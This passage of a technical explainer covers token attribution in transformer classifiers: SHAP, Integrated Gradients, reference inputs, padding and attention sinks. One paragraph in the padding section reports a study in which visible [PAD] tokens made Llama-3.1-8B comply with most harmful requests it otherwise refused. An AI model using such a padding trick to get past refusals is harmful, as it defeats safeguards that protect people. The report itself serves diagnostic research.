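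The explainer's advantage is speed. With a balanced tree, it needs about *M*(*M* − 1) runs for a text of *M* tokens, or 380 for 20 tokens and 9,900 for 100. However, the code in SHAP's *_partition.py* stops after 500 runs by default, which is too few for texts of more than 22 tokens even with a perfectly balanced tree. The code then splits any credit not yet divided within a group equally among that group's tokens.

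That is probably what happened in the walkthrough's example. "Great" and "movie" both scored 3.89, and each of the six tokens in "if you have no taste." scored −0.17, including the full stop. The full stop's score is one-sixth of its clause's total and doesn't measure the full stop's own effect. Completeness still holds, because every division preserves the total. Identical scores on neighbouring tokens are a useful warning sign. Rerunning the explainer with the same limit on runs is unlikely to help, but raising the limit will separate the tokens.

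Two adaptations of SHAP for text change how tokens are grouped or how scores are displayed, but neither makes partly masked sentences more natural. TransSHAP, from 2021, connects KernelSHAP to BERT-style classifiers and displays the scores in sentence order instead of as a ranked list. GrammarSHAP, from 2022, builds its tree from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, so it scores a noun phrase or clause as a unit before scoring its words.

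### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP replaces the masked texts with gradients. It draws a reference input *r* at random from a set of reference inputs, picks a random point α on the straight line from *r* to the text, and calculates the same product that Integrated Gradients uses. The score is the average over many draws:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{r,\alpha}\Big[(x_i - r_i) \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F\big(r + \alpha(x-r)\big)\Big]$$

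With a single reference input, this method is Integrated Gradients with random points instead of evenly spaced ones. With several, it averages Integrated Gradients scores across them. Each draw takes one run of the classifier and one gradient calculation that covers all tokens, so the number of draws doesn't have to grow with the number of coalitions.

The random points cause sampling error. For the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, with an input of 2 and a reference of 0, a draw gives 2 if it falls on the rising half of the line and 0 if it falls on the flat half. The correct score is 1, and after 100 draws the typical error is 0.1. Completeness holds only on average, so the total will usually be off, and the completeness gap is some sign of this error. GradientSHAP's scores approximate Shapley values only under strong assumptions, such as that the model is close to linear.

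### Which tokens are players

SHAP can give a token its own credit only if the masker can hide that token. In the versions that the Chinese walkthrough examines, the masker has a position for [CLS] and one for [SEP], so "What a great movie! if you have no taste." has 13 positions for its 11 tokens. The masker returns a string in which these special tokens are empty, and the classifier's tokenizer then adds them again. Hiding them therefore never changes the classifier's input, and both score exactly 0 in the example. The masker also never hides a separator within the text, such as one between a question and an answer.

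An invented heatmap that gives [SEP] a score of 0.6 could come from Integrated Gradients, but not from a complete run of the SHAP library's Partition explainer, which would give it zero. SHAP measures only differences between coalitions, and [SEP] is present in every one, so the classifier may still use the token despite its zero score. A researcher who writes separate masking code could make [SEP] a player, so two studies that both report SHAP scores may differ on whether special tokens could receive a nonzero score.

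[CLS] and [SEP] did add computing time in those versions. They split off at the top of the tree, and each split doubles the number of model runs below it, so the explainer evaluated the same masked texts four times. Under the code's rules, a full evaluation of the 13 positions takes 494 runs, about three-quarters of them repeats.

Special tokens can still receive a share of undivided group credit. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* example explains the logits of a small BERT-style classifier. In one review, the blank position at the start scores 0.314, while the words "action movies" together score only 0.291. If hiding the start token leaves the text unchanged, 0.314 can't be that token's own effect. The explainer probably reached its limit on model runs before it had separated the start token from the words next to it. The heatmap of another review in the same example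 supports this explanation, since it shows "I love sci" as a group of four tokens, one more than the visible text contains.

ferret, a library that runs several explanation methods on transformers, uses the Partition explainer and then sets the scores of all special tokens to zero. This removes such stray credit from the heatmap. It also means that the displayed scores no longer add up to the total if any credit was there. ferret explains probabilities, not logits, so a confident prediction can flatten the scores as well.

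Padding is usually not a player either. In SHAP's example *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, the program masks the text before padding it to 128 tokens. The example also passes the masker a custom tokenizer that makes whole words the players. For the text "i didnt feel humiliated", the score of "humiliated" for the label "sadness" is 6.54, while the score of "didnt" is only −0.09. The low score for "didnt" could mean that the classifier ignores the negation, or that the negation raises the output in some coalitions and lowers it in others.

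By default, SHAP's masker replaces hidden tokens with the tokenizer's own mask marker, [MASK] in BERT, or with three dots if the tokenizer has none. An option replaces a whole run of hidden tokens with a single marker, which shortens the text and moves the later words to new positions. These choices can change the model's output substantially. In SHAP's sentiment example, "I like this movie." has a logit of 5.16. Replacing "like this" with two [MASK] tokens lowers the logit by 4.56, to 0.60, while replacing both words with one set of three dots lowers it by only 0.94, to 4.22. The example changes both the marker and the treatment of runs, so it can't separate their effects.

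These details vary between versions of the library. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a correction to text masking for certain tokenizers in version 0.45.0, from March 2024. Version 0.48.0, from June 2025, added another explainer for grouped features. A study that reports SHAP scores for punctuation or special tokens should therefore state the version, the mask marker and the limit on runs.

### Where SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree

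The two methods can divide the same total differently even when both are computed exactly. In the earlier example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

The Shapley value uses only the outputs at the four corners, where each input is at either its reference value or its actual value. With both inputs at their reference values, the output is 0. Setting only $x_1$ to 1 or only $x_2$ to 3 leaves it at 0, and setting both raises it to 1. Whichever input is set last gets the whole increase, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 1/2. GradientSHAP instead gives 1 and 0, because it follows the same line as Integrated Gradients.

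Lundberg and Lee used people's intuitions to argue for the Shapley division. They told 52 participants about three men who earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and together earned $5. The Shapley value gives them $3, $2 and $0. Integrated Gradients, with a reference of zero, would give all $5 to the man who scored 5. Participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, but the comparison didn't include Integrated Gradients. Because the participants understood the rule they were explaining, their judgement is more relevant than a reader's impression of a heatmap. But the experiment tests which division people consider fair, and that doesn't determine how a classifier uses its tokens.

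The same disagreement can arise in a text classifier when two tokens, such as "dull" and a full stop, affect the output only together. SHAP splits their joint effect equally between them, whereas Integrated Gradients may give most of it to the token whose embedding the output is more sensitive to along the line. SHAP also runs the network on sentences with gaps, while Integrated Gradients runs it on blended embeddings, and both kinds of input are unnatural. If a full stop scores high under one method and near zero under the other, the cause may therefore be a real interaction between tokens or the way the network responds to one kind of unnatural input.

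## How the reference input decides whether special tokens and padding get credit

Users of Integrated Gradients or SHAP choose the reference input, and changing it alone can take [SEP] from the highest attribution score to exactly zero.

### A token that stays the same scores zero

Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - r_i$, the difference between token *i*'s embedding in the text and in the reference. If the two embeddings are the same, the token's score is zero, however sensitive the output is to that token. SHAP hides a token by replacing it with the reference version. If the two versions are identical, hiding the token doesn't change any coalition's output, so its score is also zero. Any token that differs between the text and the reference can receive a share of the total attribution.

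Take a toy classifier with two inputs, a word and a separator, whose output is their product:

$$F = \text{good} \times \text{sep}$$

In the text, good = 2 and sep = 1, so the output is 2. An absent input has the value 0.

Suppose both inputs are absent in the reference. At point α on the straight line, "good" has the value 2α and the separator has the value α. The gradient for "good" equals the separator's current value, which averages 1/2, and "good" changes by 2, so it scores 1. The gradient for the separator averages 1 and the separator changes by 1, so it also scores 1. SHAP gives the same scores, because adding the first input leaves the output at 0 and adding the second raises it to 2, which averages to 1 for each input over the two orders.

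Now suppose the reference keeps the separator. The model's output for the reference is still 0, because "good" is missing. The gradient for "good" is 1 along the whole line from the reference to the input, so "good" scores 2. The separator is the same at both ends, so it scores 0. SHAP also gives "good" a score of 2, because "good" is the only player.

| Reference input | "good" | Separator | Total |
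|---|---|---|---|
| Both absent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Separator kept | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The model and the total have not changed. Since the tokenizer adds [SEP] to every text, the contrast in the lower row is closer to one that could occur with a real classifier.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) used both conventions. It set every embedding in the reference to zero for a question classifier, but left the start and end markers in place for a translation system. Aghababaei and colleagues likewise kept [CLS], [SEP] and [PAD] in their references so that these tokens would score zero.

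The rule can also produce unintended zeros. If the reference is a row of "unknown" tokens, an emoji that the tokenizer cannot represent scores zero even if the classifier relies on it, because the tokenizer has already replaced it with the unknown token. *LIG* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients inside single transformer layers, works around a similar zero. To measure how much each position contributes to position *j*, it starts every position from the vector at *j*, so the contribution of *j* to itself is zero by construction. It replaces that zero with a value from a second calculation that uses a zero vector, scaled to fit the other scores.

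### Why no reference is neutral by nature

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends choosing a reference that has an output near zero and also conveys a complete absence of signal. An output near zero isn't enough, because a slightly altered photograph of a microscope can score zero for "elephant" and still be full of content, which then affects the attributions.

For images, a black picture is a natural candidate. Text has no equivalent, and each of the usual substitutes has a drawback.

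**The zero vector.** *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector represents the extreme case of an unimportant word. It acknowledges that no valid text has such embeddings. Layer normalization, which rescales vectors inside the network, also causes problems near zero.

Credit also depends on which part of the embedding the user sets to zero. If the reference replaces only the token part of BERT's embeddings, the position part cancels out of $x_i - r_i$. If the reference sets the whole embedding to zero, the position part stays in the difference, and [SEP] can get credit for being at position 200. *Beyond Attention* (2026) compared these options in a transformer for microbiome data, where each embedding adds a species' fixed identity to its measured abundance. In preliminary runs, a reference that kept the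 identity gave a much smaller completeness gap than an all-zero one. This is evidence of better numerical accuracy, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses a row of [PAD] tokens as its reference because training adds them to texts of every kind, so the model learns to treat them as uninformative. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the [PAD] embedding is untrained and could be close to a meaningful word by chance. The objection seems stronger for models that mask their padding correctly, because they never read a [PAD] vector during training and so can't learn that [PAD] means nothing. A [PAD] reference then puts this unfamiliar embedding in positions that the network treats as real text.

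Enguehard prefers [MASK] as the reference input because BERT's pretraining used it to stand in for words of all kinds. But pretraining hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, and ordinary fine-tuning hides none, so an input made entirely of [MASK] tokens is still off-distribution.

The unknown token stands for whatever the vocabulary lacks, such as emoji or foreign scripts. These can be more common under one label than the other, so the token may be evidence for that label.

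The **average embedding**, the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, favours no particular word, but it isn't the embedding of an actual word.

These arguments can't settle which reference is closest to neutral for a given classifier, but its output on the reference is easy to measure. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, did so for texts made up only of [MASK] or only of [PAD]:

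| Text made up of | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

As texts get longer, the output on [MASK] falls from 1.36 to 0.07, while the output on [PAD] stays between 0.69 and 1.40. Sinha Roy and Kundu therefore recommend [MASK], though for very short texts both outputs are about equally far from zero. Values above 1 can't be probabilities. If they are logits, a value near zero doesn't show that the reference is neutral, because the prediction depends on the gap between the logits. A classifier with logits of 0.07 and 2.07 on the reference gives the second label a probability of 0.88.

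Aghababaei and colleagues got a different ranking with their RoBERTa model for agency. The zero vector gave the output closest to zero at almost every text length. [MASK] gave a steady but higher output, and the average embedding gave the highest output on long texts. When they removed the highest-scoring words, scores based on [MASK] did slightly but consistently worse than the others, although [MASK] gave the smallest completeness gap. A reference that suits one classifier may therefore not suit another, so it is worth running the classifier on several candidates before choosing one.

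### How the reference's own evidence spreads

By completeness, the tokens' scores sum to the classifier's output on the text minus its output on the reference. Suppose the output on a 100-token text is 1.50. With the figures above, the scores sum to 1.43 with a [MASK] reference but only 0.38 with a [PAD] reference. The [PAD] reference therefore lowers the total by a further 1.05, although this difference has nothing to do with the text.

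A purely additive classifier makes it possible to follow this exactly. Let its output be a constant plus $w \cdot x_i$ for every token, with the same reference embedding *r* at every position. Then both methods give

$$\phi_i = w \cdot x_i - w \cdot r$$

The reference lowers every token's attribution by the same amount, $w \cdot r$. If this is 0.2, "dull" drops from 0.7 to 0.5, and a comma that contributes nothing gets −0.2. The heatmap then shows the comma as evidence against the negative label, although the 0.2 is the reference token's evidence for that label. In a transformer, the reduction varies between tokens and can fall mostly on a few of them.

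The same problem affects the partly masked texts that SHAP uses. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study this "missingness bias", in which placeholders push predictions towards one class. In their main example, a classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the prediction to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on intact and on partly hidden inputs. For language, they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by "UNKWORDS".

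The correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits *z* to *Wz* + *b*, with *W* and *b* fitted so that the prediction on a partly hidden input matches the prediction on the intact one. On the brain scans, SHAP and LIME then ranked the features better, as measured by how much of the model's original confidence the top features alone preserved. Fitting a separate correction for each proportion of hidden features reduced the bias further, including on medical questions.

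Heatmaps of logits need a separate correction for each number of hidden tokens. SHAP is linear, so with a single correction the constant *b* cancels out of every difference, and each token's new scores are *W* times its old ones. This mixes the scores for the different classes but can't move credit from [SEP] to "dull". Separate corrections can move credit between tokens because they change the coalitions' outputs relative to one another.

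### Padding

Padding differs from separators because it has a correct score, which is zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) sets out the effect of padding on a single attention head. Let *I* be the real positions and *P* the padding, with attention logits $s$ and value vectors $v$. The head's output is

$$y = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} e^{s_i} v_i + \sum_{p \in P} e^{s_p} v_p}{\sum_{i \in I} e^{s_i} + \sum_{p \in P} e^{s_p}}$$

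The attention mask, a list that marks each position as text or padding, sets $s_p$ to minus infinity. This makes $e^{s_p} = 0$, which removes the padding from both sums. In a decoder, one-way attention also removes any padding to the right of the readout position. The classifier's output then doesn't depend on the [PAD] embeddings, so the dummy axiom requires both methods to give them zero credit. A nonzero score indicates one of the following faults.

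Without an attention mask, padding can take attention from the real tokens. If the exponentials of the real tokens' attention scores add up to 6 and two visible [PAD] tokens add 1 each, the padding takes a quarter of the attention. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, identify omitting the mask in Hugging Face's library as a recurring error. They simulated it by putting up to 128 visible [PAD] tokens in front of prompts for ten chat models. With eight [PAD] tokens, Llama-2-7B gave an empty reply to "Are you a human?". Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 [PAD] tokens, but complied with 77.5% of them at 128. The Gemma models held up well. These models generate text, but a classifier built on the same kind of network processes visible padding in the same way. A high attribution score for [PAD] is then accurate, because the padding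 does affect the output.

**Pooling over padding.** Some classification heads average the final vectors at all positions. The attention mask stops other tokens from attending to [PAD], but the network still computes a vector at each [PAD] position. If a row has eight real tokens and eight [PAD] tokens, half of the averaged vectors come from padding. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) hides tokens by shrinking their embeddings towards zero, but the output vectors at those positions would still count in the average, so it applies the same mask again to the transformer's output before averaging.

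Many decoder tokenizers have no padding token, and *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) calls it a common mistake to use the end-of-sequence token instead, which gives both the same ID. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) explains that a text generator trained this way would never learn when to stop, because training ignores errors on padding. In a classifier, if the code finds the last real token by looking for the padding ID, it treats a genuine end token as padding and reads the token before it. If the code relies on a correct mask instead, the classification head may read the genuine end token, which can then receive a high score while being labeled as padding in a heatmap.

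**Shifted positions.** Some implementations count positions from the left edge of the row, so three [PAD] tokens at the front shift every word by three places. The [PAD] embeddings still don't affect the output, so Integrated Gradients gives them zero. But if a SHAP masker deletes hidden tokens, removing a [PAD] shifts every word, and SHAP credits the resulting change in output to the [PAD]. *XU-RS* avoids these shifts by changing only the embeddings and keeping the original text's attention mask and positions.

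A simple check catches most of these faults: run the same text with and without padding. Apart from rounding, the outputs should be equal.

Masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order, are an exception. According to *VoidPadding* (2026), their instruction training uses the end token both to finish a reply and to fill the remaining space. Because attention runs in both directions, other tokens can attend to this padding, and the model can then fill too much of the reply with end tokens. In one example, blocking attention to the end tokens already placed restored the correct answer. In such a model, a nonzero score for padding can reflect something the model learned.

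### Three variants of Integrated Gradients

Researchers have proposed three variants of Integrated Gradients to make its inputs look more like text.

*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* keeps the [PAD] reference but replaces the straight-line path with one that stays closer to real words. Starting from a word, the program picks a nearby word in the embedding space as the next stop. It adjusts any number in that word's embedding that doesn't lie between the current point and [PAD], then repeats until it reaches [PAD].

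Enguehard's Sequential Integrated Gradients gives each word its own reference, which is the original sentence with only that word replaced by [MASK]. The method then moves the word from the [MASK] embedding to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients, from Sinha Roy and Kundu, spaces points evenly along the straight line and replaces each with an adjusted nearby word. It also changes the reference from [PAD] to [MASK].

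All three report gains over the standard method. The table compares them on comprehensiveness, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of tokens (higher is better). The classifiers are BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, both fine-tuned on short film-review sentences. The last row comes from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the others come from Enguehard.

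| Method | Reference | DistilBERT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | [PAD] | 0.251 | 0.235 |
| Standard | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | [PAD] | 0.310 | 0.292 |
| Discretized | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | [PAD] | 0.466 | 0.393 |
| Sequential | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.392 |
| Uniform Discretized | [MASK] | 0.389 | 0.293 |

With a [PAD] reference, the Discretized path outperforms the straight line, as it did in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset in the original study, but with a [MASK] reference the straight line does better. For the standard method, changing the reference helped more than changing the path.

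The Uniform Discretized study compares its method with a standard version whose figures on these sentences match the 2021 results for [PAD]. Its reported gain on DistilBERT, from 0.248 to 0.389, therefore combines the effects of a new path and a new reference. Enguehard's standard method with [MASK] reaches 0.445 on the same kind of test, so the new path may not have helped. Sinha Roy and Kundu also report a median completeness gap of 25% for their method on DistilBERT, which is large enough to change which tokens a heatmap highlights. They report a gap of 33% for the Discretized method, while the original Discretized study reported about 4% for the same model and dataset.

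Enguehard also reports log-odds, which compares the predicted class's probability before and after masking the top tokens. This measure is less useful for comparing references because the test probably masked words with whichever token served as the reference. Gradient × Input uses no reference, but its log-odds score on BERT changed from −0.454 to −0.263 between the [PAD] and [MASK] experiments. Its comprehensiveness stayed the same on both models in the table.

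The Sequential method is simpler than it looks. Adding up one word's scores over all the numbers in its embedding gives, by completeness,

$$\sum_j \phi_{ij} = F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced by [MASK]})$$

This is the effect of replacing a single token, which doesn't require an integral. For a 25-word sentence, the Sequential method with 50 steps calculates 1,250 gradients, while 26 ordinary runs of the classifier would give the same word scores without integration error. The method also has the same weakness as deleting one token at a time: both adjectives in "a dull, boring film" can score near zero. Its good results on comprehensiveness are less surprising because that test also removes tokens from an otherwise intact text.

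Enguehard's method doesn't solve the separator problem either. In the toy classifier, removing either "good" or the separator lowers the output by 2, so each gets a score of 2 and the total is 4, although the output is only 2. Enguehard acknowledges that overall completeness is lost, and then rescales the scores. Aghababaei and colleagues found that the method improved on the standard one only in comprehensiveness on texts of up to ten tokens, and that it took about ten times as long to compute.

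### Models with a learned "absent" state

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the reference should come from training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore the original tokens after a random share of them, anywhere from none to all, is replaced with [MASK]. The model therefore learns to represent [MASK] as "no information at this position", and they use it as the reference for Integrated Gradients. Autoregressive models have no equivalent, because they learn only to predict the next token and are never trained to treat zero vectors or padding as missing information.

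This objection is valid for most explanations of decoder classifiers. Enguehard recommends [PAD] for models such as GPT-2 that lack a [MASK] token, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest [PAD] or the zero vector, but neither choice has a learned meaning. The objection applies only partly to BERT, which learned to handle a few [MASK] tokens in mostly intact text.

The argument holds better for SHAP than for Integrated Gradients. Every SHAP coalition is a text with some tokens masked, the kind of input Steerling-8B was trained on. Integrated Gradients also uses embeddings interpolated between [MASK] and a word, which never occurred in training, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as consisting of states the model was trained on. Their four interpretability metrics all concern the model's internal concepts, so none of them tests whether the token scores are more faithful.

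A learned absent state may still favor one label. A classifier produces logits even for a fully masked text, and fine-tuning on intact texts does not train it to make those logits equal. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work included masking in fine-tuning, which would let a decoder classifier learn an absent state for its own task.

### Leaving special tokens out

Many researchers avoid the problem by excluding special tokens from the scores, either before or after the calculation. In the toy example, keeping the separator in the reference excludes it beforehand, which gives "good" a score of 2 and preserves completeness. Scoring both tokens and then hiding the separator's score leaves "good" with 1 and omits half of the total. Two heatmaps of the same classifier can therefore show different scores for "good", even if both hide the separator.

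Keeping [CLS], [SEP] and BOS in the reference is reasonable because they occur in every text. The scores then measure what the words contribute when these markers are present, but they don't show how much the classifier depends on the markers themselves. That dependence can be important when a separator divides two texts. Sinha Roy and Kundu never removed [SEP] in their question-answering tests, because the model needs it to distinguish the question from the passage.

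Punctuation is different, because writers choose it and it can vary with the label. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the tokens behind a Llama model's answers with those behind its explanations of the answers. To reduce noise, they scored only "semantically meaningful" tokens, excluding punctuation and formatting markers. This assumes that the model doesn't use the excluded tokens. If a classifier had learned to recognise negative reviews by their final full stop, the same filter would remove the only correct highlight and leave plausible but incorrect ones.

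## How the start token, separators and the readout position earn credit inside a transformer

When [SEP] or the start token differs between the text and the reference input, its score depends on how the network uses that position. The softmax inside each attention head and the classification head's use of a single position explain much of this score.

### Where unused attention goes

An attention head can't give every token a weight of zero, because the softmax makes the weights add up to one. Suppose a head links direct objects to their verbs. When it processes a comma, no other token is relevant, but it still has to average some value vectors. Spreading the weight evenly would mix unrelated words into the comma's vector. Training can avoid this by giving one token a key that matches almost any query and a value vector close to zero. The head then puts most of its weight on that token and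 adds almost nothing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives this from the triangle inequality:

$$\Big\|\sum_j a_{ij} v_j\Big\| \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

If a head puts nearly all its attention weight on tokens with very short value vectors, it leaves the vector at position *i* almost unchanged.

A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks as tokens that receive a very large share of the attention but carry little information relevant to the task. The typical sinks are [SEP] and [CLS] in BERT, and the first token, strong delimiters and words with little meaning in decoders.

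Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured the pattern in BERT before it had this name. They ran the pre-trained model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP], whereas an even spread would have given the two separators in a passage a combined share of about 1/64. Earlier heads attended more to [CLS], and the deepest heads attended more to full stops and commas.

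Clark and colleagues suggested that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. For example, one head links direct objects to verbs, and it mostly attends to [SEP] when the current token isn't a noun. To check the idea, they calculated the gradient of BERT's word-prediction loss with respect to each attention weight. The gradients for attention to [SEP] become very small from layer 5 onwards, where that attention becomes high. They doubted another possible explanation, that [SEP] gathers information about the whole passage for other heads to read, because heads processing a [SEP] put more than 90% of their weight on that token and the other [SEP].

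Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) explained in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* how a large attention weight can have so little effect. They multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed value vector it scales. For [SEP], a short vector tends to offset a large weight. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], compared with −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. By this measure, special tokens and punctuation generally contributed little.

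These two studies used BERT before fine-tuning. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on seven language tasks, including sentiment in film reviews. On every task, earlier layers attended more to [CLS] and later layers more to [SEP]. On all but one task, fine-tuning changed attention most in the last two layers. A classifier therefore seems to inherit most of its attention sinks from pre-training, and heavy attention to [SEP] does not show that the separator helps distinguish the labels.

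### How sinks form in decoders

In a decoder, every later position can attend to the first token, which makes it a convenient attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) compares models trained with and without a fixed start token (BOS). When BOS always came first in training, removing it afterwards removed the sink and greatly reduced performance. In models trained without BOS, whichever token came first became the sink, though a slightly weaker one.

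Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, altered parts of the smallest GPT-2 model while it processed 300 texts, a third of them film-review sentences. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text gave to the first position:

| Change to the model | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own embedding set to zero | 0.561 |
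| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 |
| Constant part of the queries removed | 0.251 |
| Three matching columns of the key matrices set to zero | 0.367 |
| Three random columns of the key matrices set to zero | 0.563 |

The attention sink depends on the position and hardly at all on which token is there. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector at position 1 into one with a few extremely large values. GPT-2 also adds a constant vector to every query, and the key matrices turn those large values into a key that aligns with it. As a result, almost every position gives the first a high attention weight, whatever the text.

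In GPT-2, a reference input that replaces the tokens but keeps the position vectors should leave the attention sink at the first token in place. A reference that also sets the position vectors to zero removes most of the sink, so the first token's attribution score will include the effect of restoring it.

Llama encodes position by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding position vectors. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 2 reaches the same result in a different way. Its first attention layer separates the first token from all later ones, and a few neurons then add very large numbers to the first token's vector. Setting those neurons to zero shortened the vector considerably. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that, in the 7-billion-parameter version, the length of this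 vector and the attention the first token receives both jump at around layer 2. This timing alone is only a correlation, but the GPT-2 experiments show that interfering with such large numbers can weaken a sink.

Yona and colleagues also found that when one token repeats many times in a row, the same neurons give the repeated tokens unusually large vectors. A reference input made of a single repeated placeholder is such a run, so for a long text it could contain many sinks where the text has one, although the study didn't test reference inputs.

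Attention sinks don't always form at the same depth, even within one model. In Qwen3, Yang and Song (2026) observed sinks starting at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40 others (*Before Attention Sinks Form*). When they edited the vectors after a layer had computed its attention, the sinks in later layers weakened in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened in GPT-OSS. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other architectures develop sinks despite lacking one or another part of the GPT-2 mechanism. The amount of credit BOS receives in one decoder is therefore a poor guide to how much it receives in another.

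### Credit for a token that contributes nothing

Clark's tiny gradients suggest that a sink hardly matters, while the damage from removing BOS suggests that it matters a great deal. A small example reconciles them. Suppose a single attention head produces the gap between two logits. The sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of exactly 0. The words share the remaining 0.1, and their average value is 3. The output is

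$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$$

The result of interfering with the sink depends on whether the other weights are allowed to adjust:

| Change to the sink | Sink's weight | Words' total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Weight halved, other weights fixed | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| Weight halved, then all weights rescaled to sum to one | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Token removed, other weights rescaled | 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |

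Clark and colleagues' gradients correspond to the second row. They measure the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, although a softmax never changes one weight alone. The gradient is zero because the sink's value is zero. Removing the token and rescaling the remaining weights, however, multiplies every word's contribution by ten. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests these two pathways separately, by replacing the sink's value vector or by lowering its weight and rescaling the rest. In the example, replacing the value with zero would change nothing because it is already zero.

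Attribution methods that remove or interpolate the token involve the second pathway. Suppose the reference replaces the sink with another zero-value token that takes only half of the attention, and sets the value of every word to zero. SHAP with two players, the sink and the words as a group, uses four outputs. The output is 0 without the words, whether or not the sink is present, 1.5 with the words alone, and 0.3 with both. The sink therefore contributes 0 if it joins first and −1.2 if it joins second, for an average of −0.6. The same average for the words is 0.9.

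Integrated Gradients changes both at once. If the words' value and the sink's query–key product (the number that goes into the softmax) rise steadily along the line, the output at point α is

$$F(\alpha) = \frac{3\alpha}{1 + 9^{\alpha}}$$

Splitting the gradient between the two inputs gives the sink about −0.50 and the words about 0.80. Both methods give the sink a score larger in magnitude than the total of 0.3, even though the sink adds nothing to the sum.

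The sink's score is negative because it reduces the influence of words that favour the label. If those words counted against the label, the same sink would get a positive score and appear on the heatmap as evidence for it. The scores correctly measure the effect of replacing the sink with another token, but no such replacement occurs if the reference keeps the sink.

High attention doesn't imply a high attribution score. If the replacement token, like the sink, took 0.9 of the attention and had a value of zero, the sink would score 0 under both Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

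Experiments on real models fit the distinction between removing a head's output and removing its sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off individual heads in versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In deeper layers, switching off the heads that attended most to BOS reduced accuracy the least. In the example, switching off the head would remove only 0.3, while removing its sink would add 2.7.

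Interfering with the sink itself can do far more damage. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) disabled the sink's characteristic dimensions at that one token, and all four scores on an audio-visual benchmark fell to zero. Doing the same at a random token from another group of candidate sinks left performance close to normal. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main sinks in masked diffusion language models during generation causes only minor drops in performance, possibly because information can take other routes when attention runs in both directions. These experiments tested text generation and question answering, so they don't establish how large the effect is in a fine-tuned classifier.

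### Few direct measurements

Direct measurements of the credit that sinks receive in classifiers are scarce. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, come closest. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks and applied Integrated Gradients to the attention weights instead of the embeddings. With *A* for all the attention weights in a layer and $A_h$ for those of one head, the scores are

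$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Each pair of tokens gets its own score. In one example, the classifier predicted that the second of two sentences contradicted the first. The links between [SEP] and other tokens had high attention weights but received little attribution, while the links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other received the most.

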